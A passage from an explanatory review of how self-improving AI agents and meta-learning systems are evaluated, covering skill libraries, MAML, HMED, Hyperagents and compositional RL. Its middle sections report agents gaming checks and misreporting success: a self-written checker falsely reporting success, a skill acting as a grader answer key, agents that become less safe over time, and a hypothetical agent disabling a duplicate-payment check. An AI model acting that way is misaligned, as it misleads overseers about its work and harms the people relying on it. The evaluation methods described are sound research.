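Nearly all of the gain comes from the tracker. The agent usually found out what the customer needed but often ended the conversation without making the change. The tracker's list of unfinished requests corrects this for any kind of request. It supplies no part of any particular answer, so it is closer to the learning procedure, P, than to the stored components, C. Someone who saw a "skill memory" in the logs of every task and a gain of 17 points could easily attribute the gain to a part of the memory other than the tracker.

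### Skills that models write for themselves

A library can also do harm. The current version of *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 87 automatically graded tasks in areas ranging from finance to cybersecurity. The researchers compared agents with no skills, with skills written by people, and with skills the model wrote for itself. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written | Human-written |
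|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-written skills lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while human-written skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Jiang and colleagues reported a decline of only 1.3 points from self-written skills on the same benchmark. Their figure matches an earlier version, in which self-written skills made almost no difference on average.

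The design explains part of the result. In one session, a model reads the task and writes skills for it, but is instructed not to solve it. In a second session, a fresh copy of the model attempts the task with those skills. The first copy gets no feedback on whether the skills helped and can't revise them. This tests whether a model can write good instructions for a task it hasn't done, not whether it can save what worked and improve it over many tasks.

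Li and colleagues also examined a small selection of runs in detail. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini runs, the solver never opened or mentioned the skills, so bad advice in them cannot explain the failures in those runs. In the Claude Code runs, both sessions shared a single trial, and on one task writing the skills used up the run before the solver had produced anything. The average decline is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the skills.

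Where solvers did read the skills, some of the content was harmful. One skill gave a 3D scan's units as millimeters and multiplied accordingly, and two solvers submitted the result without questioning it. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the grading to accept that interpretation too, so the example is imperfect. One of the few successes was suspicious because the skill's writer had worked in the same environment that the grader would inspect. The skill listed the exact elements the grader would check, so it was an answer key for that task and would be useless for others.

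Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *FinSkillBench*, ran a similar test on investment tasks, except that the agent wrote its skills and used them within one attempt. It loaded them in 97.7 percent of attempts, but they raised the average score by only 0.5 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The median number of tokens doubled from about 20,000 to 40,000. Human-written skills added 16.2 points, but they came with financial tools that the other agents lacked, so the gain cannot be attributed to the written advice alone.

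Revising skills over many tasks can help, though not reliably. *SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups 166 tasks into 20 families, each with a common workflow. An agent starts each family with no skills and revises its library after every task, using feedback from the grader. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.7 percent without a library and 71.1 percent with one. GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 52.4 to 46.4 percent, even though it used a stored skill on 85 percent of tasks, compared with 46 percent for Opus. Frequent use shows that a library influences the agent, but that influence can lower the agent's performance.

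### When a library costs more than it saves

Researchers encountered a version of this problem long before language models. In the late 1980s, Steven Minton was working on PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules for guiding its own search. Each rule could save time when it applied, but the program also had to spend time checking whether it applied. With enough rules, the checking could take longer than the search it was supposed to shorten. This became known as the *utility problem*, and Minton measured the utility of a rule roughly as

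utility = (average saving × how often the rule applies) − average cost of checking it

Suppose the price-list agent reads a 500-token note at the start of every job. The note saves 10,000 tokens, but only on the one job in 50 where a supplier uses an unusual date format. Its utility per job is

10,000 × 1/50 − 500 = −300 tokens

The note is correct and sometimes very useful, but the agent would do better without it, or with a way to tell when to read it that takes less computation.

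Soar, a general architecture for intelligent programs, had the same trouble with *chunking*, which turns the solution to a subproblem into a new rule. Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that some new rules, which they called expensive chunks, took so long to check that learning them slowed the system down.

A large library can make a language model less accurate as well as slower, because everything in the prompt competes for the model's attention. In the customer service study, the agent succeeded 65.6 percent of the time when the entire skill library was in the prompt on every turn, and 82.0 percent of the time when it had only the request tracker and no skills. The full system used the same library but supplied a skill only when the agent was about to use the relevant tool, and its success rate was 83.6 percent. It also used about 101,000 tokens per success, compared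 with 147,000 when the whole library was in the prompt.

SkillsBench shows a similar pattern even for skills written by people. Average scores rose by 18 to 19 points on tasks that came with one to three skills, but by only 10.1 points on tasks with four or more. This comparison is less direct because the two groups contain different tasks, and those with many skills may be harder to help with.

As an agent's library grows, retrieval can take longer, so the agent could become slower from task to task even if every component is good and the way it learns has not changed. If someone then deleted half of the library, the agent could speed up because of faster retrieval, which would look like better learning.

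### Mistakes and unsafe habits that carry over

A library can preserve errors as well as good ideas. In one SEAR experiment, the agents practiced without a judge and had to decide for themselves whether they had succeeded. In one run, Opus wrote a program to check whether the robot had placed an object correctly and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Only three of those attempts were failures, and in all three the object had not moved at all. The program then reported success on 699 later attempts and was wrong on 91 percent of them. Because a reported success ended the attempt, the robot usually stopped without trying again.

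The agent saved the program's verdict in its notes as a fact, and every later session inherited it. The system did not require the agent to recheck saved lessons. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6 percent, while two others with the same setup reached 15.5 and 23.6 percent. An audit that counted only reuse would have rated this component highly.

Besides mistakes like the false check, a library can preserve unsafe behavior, even if no one intends it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) found that some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and that agents introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools. The price-list agent might finish a job faster by turning off a check for duplicate payments, then save the shortcut as a tip. If the company scores only speed and the accuracy of the table, the tip will seem to help, and the agent will apply it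 to suppliers for whom the check matters.

Ordinary scores would not reveal such a habit, so an evaluator needs separate tests for it. The evaluator can give the agent a fixed set of requests that it should refuse or handle carefully, before and after it builds up a library, and then repeat the second test with the library switched off. If the unsafe behavior disappears without the library, the evaluator can look for the item responsible. Reading the library also helps, but a harmful tip may look sensible out of context.

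Counting newly failed tasks also requires a baseline, because an agent's results vary between runs. Yu and colleagues checked whether accepted changes to an agent's memory had broken tasks it had previously solved on every attempt. Four of 42 tasks (9.5 percent) appeared to break. But when Yu and colleagues reran the same tasks with an unchanged memory, 25.9 percent appeared to break.

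## Separating components from procedure by freezing, resetting and swapping

Testing an agent with and without its library shows how much the library helps, but not whether the agent has also become a better learner. Testing for better learning requires the hybrids described in the first section, which combine an old learning procedure, P, with new components, C, or a new P with old C. Researchers have approached this by freezing part of a system while the rest adapts, by emptying a library while keeping the rules for refilling it, and by swapping parts between an experienced system and a fresh one.

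### How MAML trains a starting point

The best-known freezing experiment concerns MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), the method from the first section that learns starting weights, θ, for quick adaptation. Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published MAML in 2017. A typical task is to tell five kinds of object apart after seeing one labeled photograph of each (1-shot) or five of each (5-shot).

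Training has two loops. For each task i, the inner loop starts from θ and adapts it to the labeled examples, Sᵢ:

θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; Sᵢ)

Here L is the error and α is the step size. If there are several steps, each one starts from the result of the last. The outer loop then tests every adapted network on other examples of the same task, Zᵢ, and moves the shared starting point to reduce the total error:

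θ ← θ − η ∇ Σᵢ L(θᵢ′; Zᵢ)

The second gradient is with respect to θ, the weights before adaptation, so training favors a starting point that does well after adapting, even if it does badly at first. After training, only the inner loop runs on new tasks.

*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two reasons a starting point can do well. In *feature reuse*, the network already detects useful features and only has to connect them to the new labels. In *rapid learning*, a few gradient steps from the starting weights make large, useful changes to the features. Feature reuse is component reuse, while rapid learning is closer to a change in P, even though the gradient descent formula stays the same.

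A network with just two weights, a and b, shows how a starting point can affect learning speed. Suppose it predicts a × b, and each task is to match a different target c, with an error of ½(ab − c)². If a starts at 0, the network predicts 0 on every task, whatever b is. One gradient step with α = 0.01 changes a to 0.01 × b × c and leaves b alone, so the new prediction is

0.01 × b² × c

This step covers 1 percent of the distance to the target if b is 1, and the full distance if b is 10. Both starting points give the same predictions and contain no information about c, but the model learns much faster when b starts at 10.

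### Freezing all but the last layer

Raghu and colleagues wanted to know which of the two explains MAML's success. Their network had four layers that turn an image into features (the *body*) and a final layer that turns features into one of five labels (the *head*). The head has to adapt because the same output might mean "dog" in one task and "airplane" in the next, so they trained the network with MAML as usual and then stopped only some layers of the body from adapting to new tasks. The table shows accuracy on MiniImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, where guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

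| Layers frozen on new tasks | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| First | 46.5 | 63.0 |
| First two | 46.4 | 62.6 |
| First three | 46.3 | 61.2 |
| All four (the whole body) | 46.3 | 61.0 |

Freezing the whole body lowered accuracy by 0.6 points in one case and 2.1 in the other. The researchers also compared each layer's activity before and after ordinary adaptation using canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of units that vary together and gives a similarity score from 0 to 1. Every layer of the body scored above 0.9, while the head scored below 0.5. A second similarity measure, centered kernel alignment, showed the same pattern. Adaptation was already changing the body very little a third of the way through training.

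Adapting the body in the inner loop was mostly unnecessary during training too. In a simplified version of MAML called ANIL (Almost No Inner Loop), only the head adapts to each task, in both training and testing. ANIL reached 46.7 and 61.5 percent, close to MAML's results.

The two-weight example shows a gap in this evidence. Freezing b there would make no difference, because b doesn't move during the step, yet b makes a learn quickly. A frozen body could likewise determine how fast the head learns, for example by producing features with large values.

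Another experiment largely closes this gap. After training, the researchers removed the head and labeled each new image by comparing its features with those of the labeled examples. They used cosine similarity, which ignores how large the values are, and took no gradient steps. A body trained with MAML still scored 48.4 and 61.5 percent, while an untrained body with random weights scored 32.9 and 43.2. Because the stored features were enough to reach these scores, it is hard to credit MAML's accuracy to a readiness for fast learning.

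MAML's features were also better than those produced by ordinary training. A body trained to classify all the training categories at once scored only 39.7 and 54.4 percent in the same test. In MAML, as in BounceGrad, an objective that rewards learning new tasks produced a good set of components.

*Meta-ticket* (Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough explanation of why the body hardly moves. If the outer loop has nearly converged and the inner steps are small, the starting weights have almost no error gradient on the target examples. The labeled examples come from the same tasks, so their gradient must be small too, and gradient descent barely changes the weights. This argument assumes that the gradient is small on nearly every task, but gradients could also be large on individual tasks and cancel out on average. This may happen in the head, where the labels keep changing.

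### BOIL, where the features have to change

Raghu and colleagues note that they mainly studied standard image collections, and their test tasks resembled the training tasks. In *BOIL* (2020), Oh, Yoo and colleagues suspected that feature reuse would work less well on unfamiliar tasks. Their method, Body Only update in Inner Loop, reverses ANIL by freezing the head on each task and adapting the body. Because the head assigns each label a fixed direction in feature space, the body has to move the features of every dog photograph toward the direction assigned to "dog" in that task.

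The table shows their 1-shot accuracy, again with five categories per task.

| Trained on | Tested on | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImageNet | MiniImageNet | 47.4 | 47.8 | 49.6 |
| Cars | Cars | 45.3 | 46.8 | 56.8 |
| MiniImageNet | Birds | 40.5 | 41.1 | 44.2 |
| Birds | Cars | 32.2 | 33.1 | 35.4 |
| Cars | MiniImageNet | 27.0 | 28.7 | 33.7 |

BOIL scores highest in every row, although ANIL did slightly better on one other collection. BOIL's largest gain came when both training and testing used cars, so its advantage does not depend simply on how unfamiliar the test images are. Perhaps telling similar cars apart requires features that no general set provides. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their settings suited BOIL better than its rivals, but they report that BOIL still performs best when each method has its own best settings.

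These results support the finding about MAML, since ANIL does at least as well as MAML in every row. They also suggest that a different kind of training can produce a starting point from which the features themselves learn quickly, like the network with b = 10. Even then, Oh and colleagues found that the lower layers of the body hardly changed, so some reuse remained. Chijiwa and colleagues report a similar advantage for a method that leaves the starting weights random and learns only which connections to keep. It beat MAML-based methods on unfamiliar kinds of images, and its largest margin was at least 15 points.

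Freezing the body would not show whether BOIL has learned to learn, because the body is the only part that adapts to a new task. Freezing it would stop all learning on that task, whether the network normally learns quickly or slowly. Freezing is most informative when it barely changes performance, as with MAML.

### Emptying the library and keeping the policy

Agents with a separate library allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can delete the components and keep the procedure. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Revision Consequences*, did this with HMED (Hindsight Meta-Experience Distillation). Its library holds Task-Skills, which help the agent with tasks. A separate text, the Meta-Skill, guides how the agent finds and improves Task-Skills, including how it analyzes failures and proposes new skills. In the notation used here, the Task-Skills belong in C and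 the Meta-Skill in P.

An earlier system, MetaSkill-Evolve, also revised both kinds of text. It evaluated a Meta-Skill partly by how much the skills descended from it improved. HMED differs mainly in how it determines whether a revision of the Meta-Skill has helped.

For the reset, the researchers let each method learn on the training tasks of ALFWorld, the household simulation. They then froze what it had learned about improving skills and returned its library to the initial state. The agent built a new library in one round of practice on half of the test tasks, and the researchers measured its success on the other half.

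| Method | Success with Qwen3-32B (%) | Success with DeepSeek-v4-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 41.05 | 68.65 |
| Fixed skills | 43.28 | 70.15 |
| SkillEvolver | 42.54 | 73.13 |
| MetaSkill-Evolve | 49.25 | 76.12 |
| HMED | 50.41 | 76.67 |

HMED's lead over MetaSkill-Evolve is 1.16 points with one model and 0.55 with the other. Feng and colleagues give no error bars, and the gaps are too small to rank the two methods. With the original libraries, HMED had led by 2.6 and 4.1 points on ALFWorld, so part of that lead may have come from better stored skills, though the two tests used different tasks and are not strictly comparable.

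Both systems lead SkillEvolver by a larger margin, about 7 points with Qwen and 3 with DeepSeek. SkillEvolver improves skills but never its own instructions for improving them. Since no method kept its old library, their lead suggests that revising the Meta-Skill made the agents better at producing new skills. But the systems may also differ in other ways, so a cleaner control would be HMED with its original Meta-Skill. The table reports F(C₁, P₁₀) but not F(C₁, P₁), so the size of the improvement from revising the Meta-Skill is unknown.

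Emptying the library may also leave some components behind in the Meta-Skill, which is ordinary text and can include facts about the tasks as well as advice on how to learn. In one training run that Feng and colleagues describe, the system tried to refine its rules for "inventory loop" failures, apparently cases where the agent keeps checking what it is carrying. Such rules could help with more ALFWorld tasks but be useless elsewhere. An evaluator can check for such content by reading the Meta-Skill or testing it in a different environment.

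### Restarting the search from the same place

HMED also runs controlled comparisons during learning. When an agent's skills improve after it uses a new Meta-Skill, the Meta-Skill may have caused the improvement, or the agent may have started with a good library and easy tasks. The *branch outcome*, which is the result of one such stretch of search, mixes the effects of the Meta-Skill with those of the starting conditions.

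To separate them, HMED saves the state x from which a search began, including the library and the history. It later restores that state and runs the search twice, with the old Meta-Skill m and the revised version m′:

Δ(x) = gain(x, m′) − gain(x, m)

HMED compares the revised version with the old one from two states, the one that prompted the revision and one other, then averages the differences in gain. In one case, the revised version gained 0.06 from the first state, while the old one gained nothing. From the second state, the revised version gained 0.04 and the old one gained 0.02. The average difference was (0.06 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.04, so HMED adopted the revision.

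Feng and colleagues checked how often this comparison agreed with the branch outcome. With Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, the two agreed on 18 revisions and disagreed on 15, with 15 ties. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of simple science experiments, they agreed on 6 and disagreed on 18, with 12 ties. A system that kept whatever revision preceded a good result would therefore often have made the opposite choice from one that ran a controlled comparison.

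The controlled comparison may itself have been wrong in some of these disagreements. In the published example, every raw score is a multiple of 0.04, which would be consistent with 25 attempted tasks, so a single task may decide a comparison. Running the same Meta-Skill twice from the same state, much as Yu and colleagues reran tasks with an unchanged memory, would show how often a difference appears by chance.

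HMED also feeds the results of these comparisons into later revisions, and removing that feedback lowered success on ALFWorld from 54.11 to 49.25 percent. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because three scores in that experiment, including the 49.25, match to two decimals the scores that Feng and colleagues report for three competing methods on the same benchmark. The match could be a coincidence, since success rates on a fixed set of tasks can take only certain values, but the result needs independent replication.

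### Swapping the task agent and the meta agent

A reset creates only one of the two hybrids. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested both, along with the two original combinations. The new system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edits its own code. It combines a task agent and a meta agent in one program, and the meta agent can rewrite either agent, including its own instructions for making changes.

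The system first spent 100 rounds working on two tasks at once, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers repeated this five times, then moved one agent from each run to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level math problems as 0, 1, 6 or 7.

The agents were chosen by how much their descendants had improved on the original jobs, not by their own scores. Each generation of distance reduced the credit by 40 percent, so a child that scored 0.10 higher than the agent counted for 0.06, and a grandchild with the same score counted for 0.036. The results therefore apply to agents selected for producing good successors, and typical agents might do worse.

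On the new job, the meta agent had 50 rounds to produce better task agents while staying fixed itself. The measure of success was

imp@50 = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

where the best agent was the one with the highest score on a separate validation set. To test each part alone, Zhang and colleagues went through the recorded code changes and removed those that affected the other part. The means in the table are calculated from the five runs.

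| What the researchers transferred | Gain in each run | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The *main effect* of a part is the average gain from adding it, once without the other part and once with it. From the medians:

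meta agent: ½ × [(0.62 − 0.00) + (0.63 − 0.10)] = 0.575

task agent: ½ × [(0.10 − 0.00) + (0.63 − 0.62)] = 0.055

The two add up to the total gain of 0.63, and the meta agent accounts for about 91 percent of it. The *interaction* is the difference between what the parts achieve together and the sum of what each achieves alone:

0.63 − 0.62 − 0.10 + 0.00 = −0.09

A negative interaction means the parts partly duplicate each other. Here, the task agent adds 0.10 by itself but almost nothing once the meta agent is present. This may only be a ceiling effect, since even the best systems in this study scored about 0.7 on these test problems.

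These figures are imprecise because they come from medians of only five runs. The 95 percent interval for the task agent alone is 0.00 to 0.56. One of its runs gained as much as the weaker runs with the meta agent, while two gained nothing. Using means instead of medians lowers the meta agent's effect to about 0.51, raises the task agent's to 0.07 and changes the interaction to −0.14. The meta agent's effect is therefore large with either average, but the data do not show whether the task agent helps.

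### What the meta agent may have learned

All of these agents scored essentially zero on math grading at the start. According to Zhang and colleagues, the initial agent failed because it did not give its answers in the required format, though its model may well have had some ability to grade proofs. There are only four grades, so an agent that fixed the format and always gave the most common grade would be right at least a quarter of the time. A gain of 0.62 therefore includes at least 0.25 that requires no skill in grading.

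The paper-review job had begun with the same format failure. The transferred meta agents came from runs that had already solved this problem, while the initial meta agent often failed to solve it in 50 rounds. Being able to notice that every answer is invalid and fix the cause is an improvement in P, but it is a narrower skill than improving agents in general.

The boundary between the parts is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that their system had written reusable prompt templates, some of which specify a structured format for answers. If a template like that were in the meta agent's code, it could repair a new task agent directly. The experiment would then attribute a stored component's effect to the meta agent, because it separates code by agent rather than by function.

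Other changes look more like a better procedure. The system began to record scores across versions and store notes on which changes had helped. In one case it detected that its paper reviewer was accepting 99 percent of papers with 49 percent accuracy. After a correction, accuracy rose to 63 percent. A check for one-sided answers would work just as well for math grading and would be useful for many other classification tasks. However, paper review and math grading are similar, so a harder test would use a less closely related task.

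The robot experiment offers some evidence that depends less on getting started from zero, since agents there began at 0.060. They reached a median of 0.213 with the meta agent frozen in its original form and 0.372 when it could change, a statistically significant difference. But many early failures were programs that would not run, so learning the interface probably contributed here as well.

A longer run on math grading also weakens the case for a lasting advantage from transfer. Zhang and colleagues let both transferred and fresh agents keep rewriting their meta agents for 200 rounds. The transferred agents reached a median score of 0.640 and the fresh ones 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers argue that small gains matter more at high scores, where progress is harder. That may be true, but this gain could still be due to chance. The results are more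 consistent with a head start that fresh agents can make up if they have enough rounds to improve their own meta agents.

A head start can still be learning to learn, since a faster learner and a slower one may reach the same final performance. But an evolved agent can use more compute in each round by making more model calls, up to a time limit, so some of its speed might have come from the extra compute.

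The best way to deal with the format problem would be to repeat all four versions with a task agent that already produces valid grades. The researchers ran one experiment of this kind, combining a transferred meta agent with an existing grader that scored 0.670. The resulting grader scored 0.700, and accuracy on the full set of problems rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The system can therefore improve a grader that has no format problem. But the experiment compared the result only with the unmodified grader, so we can't tell how much a fresh meta agent would have improved the same grader.

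### A transfer that failed

Zhang and colleagues also tried to transfer agents from a customized version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The original's fixed prompt for proposing improvements was designed for coding, so they rewrote it by hand for paper review and robot rewards. The customized system scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards, compared with 0.710 and 0.372 for Hyperagents. Neither difference was statistically significant.

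On math grading, the customized system's agents had a median gain of 0.0 after 50 rounds (interval 0.0 to 0.010), compared with 0.63 for the agents from Hyperagents. Two systems with similar scores on earlier tasks can therefore differ greatly in what they carry over to a new one. The researchers conclude that the customized system had relied on the adjustments they had made and had not learned a general way to improve agents. In terms of the earlier list of places where P can change, the customized system's useful procedure came from its developers.

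However, this comparison changes more than the transferred agents. The customized system's agents worked under a fixed prompt that specified what to modify, while the agents from Hyperagents could decide for themselves. The fixed prompt might have limited even a good meta agent. Testing the customized system's agents in the more flexible setup would help separate the effect of the prompt from that of the agents.

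### Running the four-way comparison

A company could run the same kind of test on the price-list agent after its tenth job:

1. Save everything the agent can change before the first job and again after the tenth, and keep the language model the same throughout.
2. Sort the changes. Parsers and other scripts go into C. Search code, rules for maintaining the folder, and advice about testing or errors go into P. Split any file that contains both.
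3. Build four agents from the old and new versions of C and P. Check that they all work, and in particular that the old search code can open the new folder.
4. Give all four the same unfamiliar price lists, the same token budget, and some practice with the output format. Include suppliers whose lists look quite different from the first ten.
5. Let each agent learn from feedback within a job, and restore its saved state before the next.
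6. Repeat the whole comparison several times and report every run.

The score should measure learning speed, for example by the percentage of correct rows after five rounds of feedback. Also recording the score before any feedback helps distinguish a higher starting score from faster improvement.

Suppose the results, which are invented, look like this:

| | Old procedure | New procedure |
|---|---|---|
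| Old components | 40 | 50 |
| New components | 55 | 70 |

The components have a main effect of ½ × [(55 − 40) + (70 − 50)] = 17.5 points, and the procedure has a main effect of ½ × [(50 − 40) + (70 − 55)] = 12.5 points. The interaction is 70 − 55 − 50 + 40 = 5 points. The new procedure helps even with the old folder, which is good evidence for learning to learn under the strict criterion.

The main effects should be reported with the interaction. In the first section's example, where each part needs the other, three of the four agents score 40 and only the fully updated one scores 70. Each part has a main effect of 15 points, which looks like an even split, but the interaction of 30 points shows that neither part raised the score alone.

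Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. If the four averages have independent errors, each with a standard error of s, a main effect also has a standard error of s, but the interaction's standard error is 2s. Suppose individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points and the company does five runs of each version. Then s is 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, and the interaction's standard error is about 9. An interaction of 5 points would be indistinguishable from zero, and reducing its standard error to 2.5 would take 64 runs of each version. Comparing the four agents on the same price lists can reduce the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

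If the budget allows only one hybrid, the new procedure with the old components is a sensible choice. If this hybrid outperforms the original agent, the new procedure helps even without the new components. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the new procedure may work only with the new components, and the company would still need to test the old procedure with the new components.

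## Testing new combinations of known components

Some new tasks require only components the system already has. For example, the price-list agent might have one script that separates pack sizes from prices and another that removes duplicate rows, and then receive its first supplier list that needs both. To succeed, it has to run the scripts in the right order and pass the output of the first to the second.

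Learning to combine components lies between plain reuse and a new learning procedure. It is more than reuse because a system can have both components and still fail to combine them. But a system that runs the right combination on its first attempt has learned nothing from the new task, so success alone does not meet the strict criterion for learning to learn. In modular meta-learning, a programmer wrote the search that combines the modules. The experiments below test whether a system can learn to combine components itself.

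### Two sets of components

The basic design has three steps:

1. Teach the system two sets of components, A and B, one component at a time.
2. Train it to combine components from set A.
3. Test it on combinations of components from set B.

A control system skips step 2 and spends the same time practicing single components. If both systems do equally well on single components from set B, any difference in how well they do on the combinations must come from the practice in combining.

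Four simple string functions are enough for an example:

| Set | Function | What it does | Result for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | func_1 | Doubles every letter | ccaatt |
| A | func_2 | Drops the last letter | ca |
| B | func_3 | Reverses the string | tac |
| B | func_4 | Moves the first letter to the end | atc |

The function names are meaningless, so a model has to learn what each function does. In step 2, it practices problems such as func_2(func_1("cat")). Working from the inside out, it should get "ccaatt" and then "ccaat". It is then tested on func_4(func_3("cat")), which gives "tac" and then "act". Memorized answers to the set A problems don't help here, and a model that applies the functions in the wrong order gets "cta".

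Even a model that combines functions perfectly will make some mistakes on the individual functions. If it gets each function right 90 percent of the time and the errors are independent, it should get a combination of n functions right with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 81 percent for two functions and 73 percent for three. A score far below that suggests the model has trouble combining the functions.

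The combinations must also be new to the model and free of shortcuts. For example, reversing a string twice leaves it unchanged, so a model could answer correctly by copying the input. *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) uses components distinct enough that learning one should hardly affect another, such as multiplying numbers and finding the next letter of the alphabet. It also checks that the combined tasks are rare in ordinary training text by confirming that pre-trained models assign them low probability and seldom solve them from a few examples.

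### String functions that a model had never combined

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used this design with 25 string functions and the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To teach single functions, they had the model solve problems with each function's code in the prompt, then trained it on its correct solutions with the code removed from the prompts. They then split the functions into two sets, trained the model on one set using reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct final answer, and tested it on the other.

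| Practice after learning the single functions | Two functions (%) | Three functions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25 | Near 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions to pairs | 15 | At most 2.6 |

The 64 percent result is the clearest evidence that the model learned to combine functions, because the test problems were no longer than the training problems and used only functions that the model had never practiced combining. The model also reached about 15 percent on problems with four functions.

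But the ability is incomplete. A score of 64 percent on pairs is consistent with 80 percent success on each function, which would give 0.8³, or 51 percent, on three functions. The model scored only about half that. It may lose track of longer combinations, or strings that have already gone through two functions may be harder to process.

Practice on pairs of functions also changed the kinds of errors. Yuan and colleagues had another language model classify the answers to three-function problems. After practice on single functions alone, the most common error was to ignore the combination, for instance by applying only one function. After practice on pairs, that error disappeared, and the most common one was a mistake within a single function.

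On five-function problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning led the untrained model by 4 points when each had one attempt, and by about 25 points when each had 1,024. This counts against the argument some critics make that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. If that were so, the untrained model should catch up when it gets many attempts.

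The researchers then tested whether the ability transfers to a different task, Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 64, one answer is (3 + 5) × 8. None of the models were trained on Countdown with reinforcement learning.

| Learned the basics of Countdown | Reinforcement learning on strings | Success with three numbers |
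|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | About 17% |
| Yes | Single functions | About 20% |
| Yes | Single functions and pairs | About 35% |
| No | Single functions and pairs | Failed completely |

So the ability carried over to one other task, provided the model already knew the components. The effect fades quickly, since the best model solved only about 6 percent of problems with four numbers. What carried over is also unclear, because the string problems specify which functions to apply and in what order, while a Countdown player has to choose. The model may have learned a general habit of working through intermediate results, which would help with both tasks.

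### Good components that don't combine

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from mathematics problems in *OMEGA*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two types of problem separately, then tested it on problems that required both. Training greatly improved some of the separate abilities. For example, accuracy on rotating polygon problems rose by nearly 70 points from 13 percent. But on most of the combined problems, accuracy rose by about 6 points or less. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either component with a related one reduced those gains substantially.

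This experiment leaves out step 2, since the model never practiced combining anything. The model is therefore closest to the one that Yuan and colleagues trained only on single functions, which also failed. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this lack of practice likely explains the pessimistic result.

OMEGA's combinations are also harder in kind. In one pairing, the model learned to find the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the real roots of polynomials. A test problem then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, which factor as follows:

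x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is the common factor x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that listed the real roots of each polynomial would find 1 for the first and 2 and −2 for the second, and might answer that they have no common factor. Solving the problem requires using the fact that polynomials can be divided much like whole numbers, which neither type of training problem teaches. Reinforcement learning did not improve performance on this pairing. Sun and colleagues chose problems that a model cannot solve by applying one method after the other, so a failure may mean that the model lacks a necessary component.

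*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) supports this interpretation. It reports that the model did combine separately learned components in coding tasks, and attributes the difference from OMEGA's results to the type of combination. The coding tasks required merging parts of simulations, while OMEGA's mathematics problems required new reasoning steps.

### Practicing parts or whole tasks

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared training one copy of a model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, with training another copy on sequences of operations. The tasks involved data structures such as lists and search trees. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and two models from other developers showed the same pattern on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions.

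Training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations, but training on single operations helped little with sequences, especially when the model had to switch between operations. The gap was widest on tasks that required computing several branches separately and then merging them. On these tasks, the model trained on single operations performed those operations almost perfectly but scored nearly zero on the whole task.

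He and colleagues explain part of this asymmetry with a bound on errors:

error on whole tasks ≤ K × error on single operations

K measures how well single-operation practice covers the situations in whole tasks. For a task with T steps, K is at least T, so with a 1 percent error rate and 20 steps, the bound is at least 20 percent. K grows if the sequence leads to situations that are rare during practice, such as a deletion from a tree that earlier operations have left in an unusual shape. In branching tasks, the model may also have to choose between several possible next steps. Single-operation practice never includes this choice, so even perfect scores on the parts don't guarantee success on the whole task.

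Conversely, if a mistake in the first operation of a sequence always makes the final answer wrong, a model that rarely fails on sequences must rarely get that operation wrong.

Both models trained for the same number of steps, but a sequence contains several operations, so the model trained on sequences got more practice per step. Matching the total number of operations would be fairer. But the extra practice is unlikely to explain the branching result, because both models were already close to perfect on the single operations.

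A small test with tool use showed the same asymmetry. Models trained on requests needing one function call did poorly on requests needing several, while training on multi-call requests helped with both.

### Does a model need solved examples first?

Researchers disagree most sharply about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine known components from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, did arithmetic with 11 numbers represented by arbitrary symbols. In combined problems, each part used the answer to the previous one.

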